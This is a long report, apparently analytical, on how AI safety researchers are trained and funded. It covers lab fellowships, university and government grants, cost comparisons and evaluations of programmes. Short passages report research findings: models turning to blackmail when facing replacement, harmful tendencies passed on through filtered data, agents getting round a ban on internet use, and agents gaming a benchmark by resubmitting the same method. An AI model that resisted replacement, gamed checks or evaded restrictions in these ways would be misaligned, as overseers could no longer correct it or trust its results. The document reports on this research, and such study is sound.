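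The influence could be less direct. A think tank that depends on a donor with Anthropic shares may choose to write about a different company without anyone asking it to. This would be hard for an outsider to detect, because outsiders rarely know which reports a think tank decided not to write.

Funders have adopted several safeguards. Astralis has well over a dozen donors, none of them dominant, and takes no money from governments, major AI companies or those companies' employees. It plans to give about $100 million in 2026, which suggests that a funder can refuse such money and still be large. But Manifund's description of the rule doesn't mention investors in AI companies, who may have more to gain than employees.

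Coefficient sometimes invests in companies that work on AI safety or biosecurity, and it also funds research and advocacy on AI policy, which could affect the value of those companies. In October 2026 it said that, by default, it and Good Ventures would give their shares in such companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes mosquito nets. The charity says Coefficient forecasts that such investments will total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. Giving the shares away means that Coefficient's staff will have no financial reason to prefer a policy that helps a company Coefficient has backed. The arrangement doesn't cover any shares that Coefficient's donors personally own in AI companies.

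Neither safeguard helps when the donor is anonymous. Habryka's first list of donors to Lightcone Commons included two anonymous donors, who together offered at least $5 million. They may have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as not wanting strangers to ask them for money. But a grantee can't disclose a conflict of interest it doesn't know about, so Lightcone Commons could at least tell grantees whether an anonymous donor works for an AI company or owns a large stake in one.

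How strict a grantee should be about donations depends on what it does. A course provider can accept a gift from an Anthropic engineer without much risk, especially if she is one donor among many. METR publishes judgements about whether Anthropic's models are dangerous, so it is right to refuse the same gift. Most organisations fall between the two, and few have published a rule as clear as METR's. They would find it easier to adopt one before the new donors arrive than after they have hired staff with the money.

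## Fellowships and grants run by AI companies, universities and governments

AI companies also fund outside safety research directly. Anthropic and OpenAI run fellowships that, like MATS, provide a mentor and a stipend and usually lead to a paper. Universities and governments support similar research in other ways, so a newcomer may be able to start a career in AI safety without going through an independent organisation.

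### Fellowships at Anthropic and OpenAI

The Anthropic Fellows Program lasts four months. According to Anthropic, its researchers pitch project ideas, and each fellow chooses one and develops it with a mentor. Fellows get about $15,000 a month for computing. A University of Chicago notice for students, *Anthropic Fellows Program*, lists a stipend of $3,850 a week in the US, with lower rates in the UK and Canada.

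That is about $16,700 a month, more than two and a half times what MATS will pay from January 2027. Including the full computing budget, each fellow costs Anthropic about $127,000, not counting benefits or the mentor's time. At MATS's autumn 2026 rates, the same sum covers a fellow's stipend and computing for more than eight months.

Anthropic's fellows get little special access to its models. They mostly use open-weight models and the paid interfaces available to any developer, according to the University of Chicago. A MATS fellow with an Anthropic mentor can run much the same experiments. The main advantages of Anthropic's own programme are the pay and the chance to impress a possible employer.

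Anthropic wants each project to lead to something public, such as a paper. In one project, fellows had a model with a preference for owls write sequences of numbers, then trained a second model on those numbers. The second model also came to prefer owls. Harmful tendencies spread in the same way, even when the fellows filtered the data. The effect appeared only when both models had the same base model. This matters in practice because developers often train new models on the output of older ones. In another project, fellows put 16 frontier models in simulated companies and found that models from different labs would resort to blackmail when they faced replacement.

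More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and Anthropic says over 65% have published work from their fellowship. The figure for one earlier cohort was over 80%. Recent fellows have had less time to publish, which probably explains some of the gap.

Over 35% of fellows from past cohorts went on to work full-time on safety at Anthropic. If that applies to nearly all of the 200 fellows, Anthropic has hired about 70. Glass.ai found only 119 safety staff at the company in March 2026, so the fellowship may now be one of its main ways of hiring safety staff. Anthropic also says many other fellows went to work on safety elsewhere, but doesn't give a number.

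OpenAI's fellowship is newer. OpenAI (2026) announced it in April as a pilot running from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Fellows get a stipend, computing support, mentors from OpenAI and credits for its models, but no access to its internal systems. They can work at Constellation in Berkeley. OpenAI expects each fellow to produce a paper, a benchmark, a dataset or something similar. It didn't give the size of the stipend in its announcement. The first cohort is still at work, so there is no hiring rate yet. Neither company says in its public description whether it can review or hold back a fellow's paper.

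The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) notes that OpenAI announced the fellowship hours after The New Yorker published a critical investigation by Ronan Farrow. Farrow reported that OpenAI had dissolved two internal safety teams and no longer listed safety among its most significant activities in its tax filings. OpenAI must have planned the fellowship earlier, though it may have chosen when to announce it. Outside fellows without access to internal systems are a poor replacement for staff who have it.

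Google DeepMind doesn't seem to have published terms for an equivalent safety fellowship. Some of its researchers mentor at MATS, and in 2026 it joined Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and others in offering up to $10 million for research on the safety of interacting AI agents. Manifund lists awards of up to $300,000, or $300,000 to $1 million for larger projects, over one or two years.

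Other companies have started to give grants. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, promised in October 2026 to provide computing worth $250 million over five years for UK research on the safety and security of AI agents. Mercor, which sells training data to AI developers, has committed $5 million to safety research. It pays the researcher's institution, which can be a university, a non-profit or a small start-up that doesn't sell training data. Such programmes can be short-lived. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading labs, set up a safety fund of more than $10 million in 2023. It announced no new grants in the first ten months of 2026 and appears to be winding the fund down.

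### What a university offers

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, has offered PhD fellowships that cover five years of tuition and fees. Students in the US, UK and Canada get $40,000 a year to live on, and the fellowship includes a $10,000 fund for expenses such as travel and computing. By comparison, an Anthropic fellow earns $40,000 in less than 11 weeks and can spend more than $10,000 on computing in the first month. The PhD fellowship has been paused since autumn 2026 while the institute reassesses it.

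A student who accepts the lower pay gets some things a short fellowship can't provide. She can spend a year on a method that fails and still have time to try another. Reviewers with no particular interest in AI catastrophe will read her papers and may notice assumptions that her colleagues share. She will probably teach. She finishes with a qualification that employers outside AI safety recognise, which is useful because the field depends on a few donors. A university research centre can turn one professor's interest into courses, postdoctoral jobs and a succession of students.

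The main disadvantages are limited access to frontier models, little computing power and slow progress. Matthew Marge, who manages a US government programme for university research on AI, told the US National Science Foundation that some of the most ambitious research needs both a company's scale and a university's depth, and is difficult to do in either place alone. A shared cluster such as the Center for AI Safety's helps with computing but doesn't provide access to unreleased models.

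The slow pace of a doctorate is harder to fix. Someone who started a five-year doctorate in autumn 2021 chose a subject more than a year before ChatGPT came out. By the time she finished, the systems she had planned to study would have been several generations old. This may matter little to a student of mathematical theory, but a student who tests chatbots' safeguards might have to change topic every year.

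### Independent bodies that work through universities

Some independent organisations try to make it easier to combine a university career with AI safety work. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which commissioned one of Apart's sprints, pays for extra support and leaves teaching and supervision to universities. The foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* names 14 fellows, chosen from 240 applicants. They get budgets for conferences, computing and other needs, and can work with the foundation's researchers. Those ranked in the top 1% of applicants can also receive up to $40,000 a year in living costs for up to three years. According to the listing *PhD Fellowship, Cooperative AI (2026)*, fellows may also get early access to new models, the lack of which is one of the main weaknesses of academic research.

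At least nine of the 14 fellows were already PhD students, at universities including Oxford, MIT and Carnegie Mellon. Three had been through MATS or were there at the time, so people can take both routes. One fellow plans to look for the circuits inside models that let AI agents coordinate in secret. Another is building a test environment with decoy agents that try to expose colluding agents. These projects suit a foundation that wants a few people to spend years on a narrow subject. Applications for the Cooperative AI Foundation's *2027 Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship* close on 20 December 2026.

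PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) looks for fellows with expertise in fields outside AI alignment, such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology and philosophy. Most fellows have a doctorate or are working on one. Each spends about three months on a project with a mentor from AI alignment.

In summer 2024, PIBBSS had 12 fellows, most of whom worked from the offices of the London Initiative for Safe AI. Matthew Clarke, a biomedical researcher, studied sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into features that researchers hope to interpret one by one. He found that features often occur together, so studying them separately may be misleading. Yevgeny Liokumovich, an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, worked on the mathematics of how models learn. He may later supervise PhD students in AI safety, so the three-month fellowship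 could influence research for many years.

The evidence that PIBBSS makes a difference is limited, but in one respect it is more convincing than the evidence for MATS. Many MATS applicants already want to work in AI safety and are trying several ways to enter the field. An assistant professor has a good job in another field and little reason to leave it, so it is easier to believe that he would not have changed subject without the fellowship. PIBBSS claims only that his move "may not have otherwise happened". Six of the eight mentors who rated their project's outcome gave it at least 7 out of 10. One described a fellow's work as "a 70th percentile paper" in interpretability, which is a respectable result after three months but not a breakthrough.

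PIBBSS is also short of secure funding. It dropped its closing retreat in 2024 to save money, and one of its four named funders that year, the Long-Term Future Fund, has since closed. Its latest fellowship is in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027. PIBBSS says past fellows have gone to Anthropic, Google, the UK AI Security Institute and several universities, or have started organisations, but doesn't say how many took each route.

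### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) does its own research and funds research by others. Its Alignment Project launched in July 2025 with over £15 million and had grown to £27 million by the time it announced its first grants in February 2026. The project's backers include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI, the Canadian and Australian governments, and several philanthropic funders.

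UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, then sent the full proposals to expert reviewers. Sixty received funding, about 7% of applicants. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and some recipients also get computing power and regular advice from an AISI researcher.

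The chosen projects suggest that the institute wanted to fund people whom the fellowships might miss. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, and what an AI system should remember or forget about its users. Physicists at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. Money also went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which is building a system in which one part proposes explanations and another checks them in language that people can read. Four projects are in Canada and get up to $165,000 a year each, presumably in Canadian dollars, according to *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026).

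OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. In Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, the company argued that outside researchers can explore ideas that don't fit any one organisation's plans, and that some might still be useful if today's methods stop working. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* denies that its money affects how AISI selects projects, and says the projects it funds had already been vetted. This is plausible for the first round, because AISI had run most of the selection process before it announced OpenAI as a backer. A future round would be a better test, since officials would know from the start which companies they hoped would contribute.

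It isn't clear when that round will take place. In February the institute said applications would open in the summer. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says that applications are closed and that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

### AI Forge

The US programme, AI Forge, is more tightly controlled. DARPA, the US military's agency for advanced research, set it up with the NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It will fund university research on understanding AI systems, controlling them and protecting them from attack.

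Researchers must choose from 15 challenges. According to DARPA (2026), these draw on a January 2026 workshop with eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of government agencies. The companies' involvement is in some tension with the NSF's justification for the programme, which is that companies neglect many problems that matter for national security but have no immediate commercial use. But the companies also know best where current methods fail. The organisers plan to revise the list of challenges every six months.

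According to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, each university can submit one five-page proposal per cycle. A council invites selected teams to a "Pitch Day", then decides which of them to fund. Winners in the first cycle could receive up to $1.5 million for 12 months, plus computing and access to models. They should release their work under an open-source licence that lets others reuse it freely.

The head of each project must be a US citizen or permanent resident, which excludes some of the foreign researchers American AI departments rely on. Independent organisations can't apply, although a university may be able to include one as a subcontractor. A one-year grant covers only about a fifth of a doctorate, so a professor who hires a student with it will need to find the rest elsewhere.

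Universities are interested all the same. DARPA's *AI Forge* reports nearly 130 responses to its first request for information and tells AI companies the programme will give them access to top university talent. In August 2026, seven months after the workshop, AI Forge had no active projects. Proposals for the second cycle were due on 6 November.

### How the four kinds of institution compare

The table describes what is typical, and there are exceptions in every column.

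| | Frontier lab | University | Government institute | Independent organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to frontier models | staff can study unreleased models; fellows mostly can't | public models, unless a lab or funder arranges more | UK AISI has priority access to top models | public models; a few evaluators get more by agreement |
| Computing | far more than anyone else | scarce; depends on grants and shared clusters | substantial at UK AISI | from almost none to $8,000 a month for each MATS fellow in autumn 2026 |
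| Freedom to publish | employer decides; fellowships aim at public results | high | security rules and agreements with companies may limit it | high, except where a lab's access agreement limits it |
| Security of employment | high pay, but no guarantee | several years for a PhD student; permanent for tenured staff | depends on political support | often depends on the next grant |
| Speed | can start at once | months for a grant, years for a doctorate | seven months from launch to first awards at the Alignment Project | a weekend for a sprint, months for a fellowship |
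| Who sets the questions | the company | the researcher, within what funders will support | officials, sometimes with advice from companies | staff, mentors and funders |

AI companies, universities and governments can offer better access, computing and job security than independent organisations, whose main advantages are speed and the freedom to choose a research question. A fellowship that lets lab employees choose most of the projects gives up part of that freedom, and may then differ from a lab's own programme mainly in who pays for it.

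### Do independent programmes supply the labs with staff?

Some people do not mind if fellowships act as internship programmes for AI companies. Critics object that donors are paying to find and train staff for some of the world's richest companies, and that those staff help the companies build powerful AI sooner.

The complaint about money is largely justified. Anthropic spends up to $127,000 in stipends and computing on each of its own fellows and hires more than a third of them, which works out to up to about $360,000 per hire. That money also pays for research, so only part of it is a recruitment cost. But when Anthropic hires someone from MATS, donors have paid for the trial instead. MATS could ask the labs to cover the cost of fellows whom their employees mentor. The labs can clearly afford it, though they might then expect even more influence over who gets in.

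It is harder to judge whether the alumni speed up AI development. Few of them seem to move directly into making models more capable. By Clay's count, 4.5% of alumni, or about 27 people, work at frontier labs but outside dedicated safety teams. Some of these people may still do useful safety work, and some members of safety teams may do work that mostly improves the product.

Safety research can help a company release models sooner. An Anthropic fellow developed a method that uses only a few examples to block whole classes of jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). Anthropic says the method became a key part of the protections it uses for models that could help people do serious harm. The fellow's work may have brought the release of those models forward, if Anthropic would have delayed them without it, or it may have made them safer, because Anthropic would have released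 them anyway with weaker protections. People outside the company can't tell which is true, and the fellow may not know either.

Defenders reply that the labs make the decisions that matter most, so careful people should be there when they do. The jailbreak method supports this, since an outsider with the same idea would have had to persuade Anthropic to adopt it. The Hugging Face case also supports it, since an internal team at OpenAI banned the agents from using the internet two months before anyone outside knew of the problem.

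But being inside a company doesn't guarantee influence. The agents got out again in July despite the ban. Farrow's report that the company had dissolved two safety teams suggests that safety staff can lose their positions when priorities change. Glass.ai also counted safety staff at four labs and found that they made up only about 3% of the workforce, though the true share may be higher.

Defenders also point out that many alumni never join an AI company. About 10% of MATS alumni have co-founded an organisation that is still active, and others work for governments or evaluators such as METR. But no major programme seems to publish a full breakdown of its alumni by employer, so donors can't tell whether a fifth or two-thirds of MATS alumni work at AI companies. MATS must already have most of this information, because it reports how many alumni work in the field.

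The available figures suggest that fellowships do not mainly staff the labs' capabilities teams. It is more plausible that they draw good researchers away from work that only outsiders can do. An evaluator or a university loses something when a promising researcher goes to Anthropic, even if she does excellent safety work there. Pay is probably a major reason, since few people would choose a one-year contract at a charity over a job with several times the salary. Donors who want more alumni to stay outside the labs may therefore achieve more by funding secure, well-paid jobs at independent organisations than by funding more fellowship places.

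## What the cases share, where they differ, and how good the evidence is

The programmes for newcomers differ most in how selective they are and how much money participants receive. The table compares them with two part-time programmes, AI Safety Camp and SPAR (the Supervised Program for Alignment Research), whose participants do a research project online over three months.

| Programme | Who gets in | Length | Cost per person | Output | Main funder | What it counts as success |
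|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apart sprint | anyone | a weekend | about $40 | short report | sponsors and Apart's donors | reports, invitations to continue |
| BlueDot course | about three-quarters of applicants in 2022 | 25–40 hours | about £440 in 2022 | discussions, sometimes a project | Coefficient Giving | an "impactful role" within six months |
| AI Safety Camp | no recent figure | 3 months, part-time | about $400, or up to $2,000 with stipends | team project | small donors and the Survival and Flourishing Fund | jobs, new organisations, papers |
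| SPAR | 13–33% of applicants | 3 months, part-time | no figure | project shown at a Demo Day | Kairos, the group that runs it | papers, prizes, jobs |
| Apart Fellowship | 2–8% of sprint projects | 4–6 months, part-time | about $5,000, plus donated computing | paper | Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund | papers, placements |
| MATS | 4.3% of applicants in summer 2025 | 10–12 weeks full-time, usually followed by 6–12 months | $103,000–$174,000 on average | papers and posts | Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview | alumni working in AI safety, new organisations |
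| Anthropic Fellows | no figure | 4 months, full-time | up to $127,000 | paper | Anthropic | papers, hires |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | no figure | nearly 5 months | no figure | paper, benchmark or dataset | OpenAI | no results yet |

The costs for MATS and Anthropic cover only stipends and computing.

MATS spends at least 2,400 times as much on a fellow as Apart spends on a hackathon participant, partly because a fellow may stay for more than a year, but also because MATS spends far more per hour. Its ten-week programme costs up to $81 for each hour a fellow works, including $31 for the stipend and $50 for computing. AI Safety Camp costs roughly $3 to $15 an hour, and an Apart hackathon costs about $2 to $3 if participants work for 15 to 20 hours over the weekend. These programmes are cheaper mainly because participants support themselves. A former participant, commenting on *This might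 be the last AI Safety Camp*, guessed that the camp was about 50 times cheaper than MATS, and thought it had less impact but was clearly worth the money.

Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot, Apart and MATS, so a change in its priorities could affect several routes into the field at once. MATS Research has said it could not run its upcoming programmes without donations from Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy.

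Nearly all the programmes count papers, jobs or both. BlueDot tried to work out how many graduates of its 2022 course would have entered the field anyway, but the totals that programmes usually publish include these graduates. METR and the Center for AI Safety's newsletters have no participants, so they need a different measure. METR, for instance, could report how often its findings led a lab to change or delay a release.

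### Too many applicants and too few people to hire

According to a spring 2026 estimate, 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish AI safety research fellowships that year. That is about twice as many as worked in the whole field in 2025, by McAleese's count. Even so, many fellowships accept less than 3% of applicants, and a good number of them leave places unfilled.

One applicant spent 22 hours applying to MATS, according to *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025). If that was typical, the roughly 1,400 people who completed every stage for summer 2025 spent about 31,000 hours applying. The 98 who got in then did about 47,000 hours of research over 12 weeks. Applicants can reuse many of their answers elsewhere, so less of the application time is wasted than the total suggests.

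Employers struggle to find senior researchers, research managers, heads of operations and grantmakers. A general operations job may attract hundreds of applicants, but often hardly any of them meet the requirements.

John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS Research in late 2025, and his report explains how both problems can exist at once. A new researcher needs someone experienced to check her plans and catch her mistakes. Experienced people are scarce, and each can supervise only a few juniors well. Employers therefore look for people who need almost no supervision.

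A hypothetical organisation has two senior researchers, who can each supervise three juniors, and it already has six juniors. It advertises a post and gets 300 applications, 30 of them from people who would be good researchers after a year's guidance. It has to turn all 30 away, even if a donor offers to pay them, and it keeps looking for a third senior researcher. Training more juniors increases the number of applicants waiting for supervision. It will eventually produce more senior researchers, but only if someone supervises the juniors in the meantime.

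Managers also can't spare the time to deal with a bad hire. They rely most on having worked with a candidate or on a trusted colleague's recommendation, and give less weight to degrees, interviews and even publications. This makes it hard to hire a good researcher whom nobody well known has worked with. A fellowship can solve this, because the mentor sees the fellow's work for months and can tell an employer about it.

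Some managers said a three-month trial is often too short to distinguish researchers who can work independently from those who do well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them see four or five times as many candidates but produce less research. Several organisations also wanted mentors to assess every fellow on a standard form, because professors tend to praise all their students highly.

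MATS chose whom to interview and, because it runs a fellowship, benefits from the conclusion that fellowships are crucial for hiring. The report also summarises impressions and does not count vacancies. But the complaint about three-month projects applies to MATS itself, so Teichman included at least one finding that is inconvenient for the organisation. His explanation fits the low acceptance rates, which a simple shortage of talent would not produce.

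Fellowships do less to fix the other shortages, because most select people for research ability. A charity can hire an accountant from any industry, but someone who runs a fellowship or manages researchers usually needs to know the field. Research managers don't have to be outstanding researchers, so some fellows could probably achieve more by managing other people's projects than by doing their own. They would need to be taught how to manage research, and few programmes teach it.

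Treating rejected applicants better would be a cheaper improvement. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* offers template letters that point people to other opportunities and ways to improve. This would most help people who were good enough but applied in a year when the right mentor had no space.

### AI Safety Camp and SPAR

SPAR pairs participants with professionals who work on AI risks. Participants choose to work 5 to 20 hours a week, and the programme ends with a Demo Day that AI safety organisations attend, according to SPAR's *Research program for AI risks*. In spring 2026 SPAR offered more than 130 projects, about 50% more than in the previous round, and added biosecurity as a subject. In autumn 2025, 13% of people who applied to one or two projects got a place, compared with 33% of those who applied to six to ten, according to SPAR.

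AI Safety Camp works around the shortage of mentors by accepting less experienced project leads. Someone with a suitable idea can apply to lead a team without a complete research plan, and the organisers will help to improve it. One organiser has said that this lower bar lets the camp run many more projects, though some leads are learning on the job along with everyone else. The 2026 camp had 27 projects and asked participants for 10 hours a week, according to Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's *AI Safety Camp 11 (Virtual Edition 2026)*.

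AI Safety Camp can run on very little money. In its appeal for the 2026 edition, it said $40,000 would pay for 25 projects, $70,000 for 35 projects and a third organiser, and $300,000 for 40 projects with stipends. The stipends are small ($1,500 for a project lead and $1,000 for a team member), and the camp offers them only to people who say the money would help their work.

### The Arb evaluation

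AI Safety Camp is also unusual because outsiders have evaluated it. Its organisers paid Arb Research $10,000 to estimate the camp's impact, and Holton and Yagudin published the results in January 2024. They mainly asked how many people had joined AI safety research who would not have done so without the camp.

A survey of participants from every camp got 24 replies, about 10% of the total. The researchers also looked up 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, whether or not they had answered the survey. These camps were all online, and enough time had passed to see what participants did next.

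Twenty-one of the 101 had published nothing on AI before the camp but had published something since, not counting the camp project and its follow-ups. Holton and Yagudin then removed people who already had research experience in AI or a related field. That left eight people, or 7.9%, who had plausibly changed direction after the camp. In the survey, four of the 24 respondents (16.7%) said the camp had been pivotal. If it was not pivotal for anyone who didn't reply, the share drops to four out of 249, or 1.6%. Holton and Yagudin settled on an estimate of 5 to 10%, with 70% confidence.

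To get the cost of each new researcher, they divided the camp's annual budget by the number of people it would convert, assuming 100 participants a year:

| Annual budget | If 5% become researchers | If 10% become researchers |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $12,000 each | $6,000 each |
| $300,000 | $60,000 each | $30,000 each |

Their summary gives the two middle results, $12,000 to $30,000. By comparison, they estimated that the Long-Term Future Fund had paid about $53,000 a year for each person it supported to learn research skills, and many of these people might have entered the field anyway.

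BlueDot's estimate for its 2022 course is similar. It credited the course with bringing in most of a group of 20 people, out of 342 offered a place. If that means 15 people, the share was 4.4% and each cost about £10,000. The two figures support each other only weakly, because both depend on someone judging from a person's history what that person would otherwise have done.

The Arb study's main weakness is that it has no comparison group. Some of the eight may have been about to start publishing anyway when they joined the camp. The sample is also small, and eight people out of 101 is consistent with a true share of anywhere from about 4% to 15%. The method misses people who do useful work without publishing, and Holton and Yagudin did not judge the quality of anyone's research.

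Arb wasn't fully independent either. Both of its directors had attended the camp, and the organisers commented on a draft. The report names one of the directors, Gavin Leech, as a typical researcher produced by the camp. But Holton, who led the investigation, began with more doubt than most self-assessments would. Holton had expected to find that nearly all participants were heading for AI safety anyway, and was surprised by how many owed their careers to the camp.

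The discussion under the report shows how much such estimates depend on assumptions. Holton first calculated that $1 million spent on the camp would produce 333 years of research if each new researcher worked for ten years. A reader pointed out that the Center for AI Safety's method for comparing programmes counts each year of research as worth 20% less than the one before, so ten years count as about four and a half. The method also gives engineers much less weight than scientists, so Holton assumed that half of the new researchers were engineers and ignored their work. With both changes, his estimate fell to about 75 years. He added that a three-year delay before people started work would halve that figure.

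### Why the usual figures mislead

The Arb study suggests how far a survey can overstate a programme's effect. The camp looked twice as effective in the survey as in the records of the 101 people, although the two groups came from different camps and the numbers are small. Besides the bias in who replies, respondents may give the programme too much credit.

Selection distorts the figures even when everyone replies. If MATS became better at spotting talent and worse at training people, the share of its alumni who work in AI safety could still go up.

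Programmes also count some of the same people. Apart, for example, includes places at MATS among its placements. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go*, 139 of the 647 alumni had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before the fellowship under which Clay listed them, and 72 had done one afterwards. If every programme counted all its alumni, together they would count these 647 people at least 799 times. The real overlap is probably larger, because people are less likely to mention junior programmes on LinkedIn, where Clay found most of his information.

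One reader of the Arb report described such a path. They left a job, did a project at AI Safety Camp while taking an introductory safety course, then went through two MATS programmes and won a grant for independent research. Four organisations could count this person, and each may have helped.

The Shapley value, from game theory, is one way to divide the credit. It averages what each programme adds across every order in which the programmes could have come. In an invented example, 10% of a group would enter the field with no help, 20% after a course alone, 40% after a fellowship alone and 60% after both. The course adds 10 percentage points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its share is 15. The fellowship adds 30 if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its share is 35. Together they get credit for the 50 points they added, whereas the usual way of counting would credit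 each with all 60.

In its response to the Arb report, MATS mentioned the Shapley value but thought it was often too hard to apply. MATS suggested judging each programme by how well it does its own part of the training. This is a reasonable way to judge whether a course teaches well, but a donor can't use it to decide between funding the course and funding the fellowship. The calculation above also depends on knowing what happens to people who take only one programme or neither, which is mostly unknown.

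### Measuring the difference a fellowship makes

Following up applicants who just missed a place would help. Suppose, in another invented example, that 80% of a programme's fellows end up in AI safety, compared with 50% of those applicants. The programme can then claim to have added 30 people to the field for every 100 fellows. If each fellow costs $100,000, the programme has spent $125,000 for every fellow in the field, but about $333,000 for every person it added.

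The comparison works best for people very close to the cut-off. It is weaker evidence of the programme's effect on the strongest fellows, who may have gained less because they would have done well anyway.

MATS already has most of what it would need to compare the applicants it admits with similar ones it turns down. Its mentors rank the applicants they would like to take, and the last person a mentor admits is usually about as good as the first one the mentor turns down. A cohort with 100 mentors could provide up to 100 such pairs, though some of the people turned down will get a place with another mentor.

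MATS or an outside evaluator would then have to follow both groups for two or three years and define success the same way for both. Applicants could agree to the follow-up when they apply, so that the evaluator could also contact people with no public profile.

An evaluator needs about 40 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 50%, and about 290 in each to detect a difference between 80% and 70%. MATS could therefore detect a large effect from a single cohort, but would have to combine several to detect a small one. Arb's study, which traced 101 people, cost $10,000. Even at five times that price, the comparison would cost less than half as much as one typical MATS fellow.

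Some applicants who just missed a place will join another fellowship, so the comparison would measure how much MATS adds when other programmes exist. That is what a donor choosing between them wants to know, but it wouldn't show what would happen if all the fellowships closed.

Competition for jobs is a harder problem. Suppose METR has one vacancy and hires a MATS fellow instead of someone who just missed a place at MATS. The comparison would count this as a gain for MATS, but the field has no more people than if METR had hired the other applicant. The field may still benefit if the extra training made the fellow a better employee. If employers can take only as many juniors as their senior staff can supervise, as Teichman found, fellows probably often take jobs that other applicants would have filled, and the true gain in the example would be less than 30.

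### AI systems that do junior research

AI agents can now do some of the work that fellows do, such as trying out a training method and measuring the result. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested how well Anthropic's models could do this. Chen did the research as an Anthropic fellow.

The study covered ten known faults in language models, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed ways to train the fault out of a small open-weight model, and tried them. Each attempt got about half an hour on one chip. The agents could see one another's results and continued for up to 48 hours or until they stopped improving. They were not allowed to train on the test questions or copy a stronger model's answers.

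For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed, using the formula (*s* − *s*₀) / (1 − *s*₀), where *s*₀ is the model's score before training and *s* is its score afterwards. A method that raised a model's score from 40% to 70% would have closed half the gap. They combined the results from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which gives a method zero overall if the score on even one benchmark does not improve.

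For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. All had written a paper on at least one of the ten faults. They produced 30 ideas for seven of the faults, and Chen and colleagues tested them all. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for six human proposals.

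An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $130, not counting the chips, while one researcher's eight hours cost $1,200.

This comparison favours the agents, because they could learn from each attempt while the researchers submitted one idea and could not revise it. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so part of it was probably luck. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison. They see the results as evidence that agents can find many promising methods for people to refine. They also note that researchers at frontier labs, with more time and stronger incentives, might have done better.

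But human guidance didn't seem to help the agents. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from one of the researchers' ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two sets did about equally well. If experienced researchers' ideas made no difference, a newcomer's probably wouldn't either, at least for problems of this kind.

The agents had clear targets, though. People had decided which faults to study, chosen and checked the benchmarks, and written rules against cheating. A monitor still found cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance. Many important questions in AI safety have no such benchmark. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research on these questions could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice.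 Developers would then be confident that an unsafe model was safe.

Results can also fail outside the experiment. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reported an earlier study in which agents looked for ways to use a weak model to supervise a stronger one. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the agents did better than human researchers, but the gains disappeared in production.

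The managers Teichman interviewed expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. They wanted more people who can choose good questions and direct AI systems. They also said experienced engineers get more out of AI tools because they notice badly designed code, whereas juniors often accept it and someone has to rewrite it later.

This weakens the case for training junior researchers as extra labour. For $100,000, less than the average cost of a MATS fellow, a mentor could run an agent for 25,000 hours, again not counting the chips. The case for training future senior researchers is stronger, since someone has to decide what to test and notice when an agent's result is wrong. But today's senior researchers learned to do this partly by running experiments themselves, so a fellow who leaves all the experiments to an agent may learn less, even while publishing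 more.

Fellowships could respond by having fellows build benchmarks, repeat some of the agents' experiments by hand and look for mistakes in the rest. But if a fellow needs five years to develop good judgement and AI systems develop it in three, the training will come too late to be of much use. Employers' forecasts are an uncertain guide to whether that will happen. A reader asked how well MATS's previous report on hiring, by yams, Jones and colleagues, had held up since 2024. MATS replied that it hadn't formally checked but thought the report had been broadly right.
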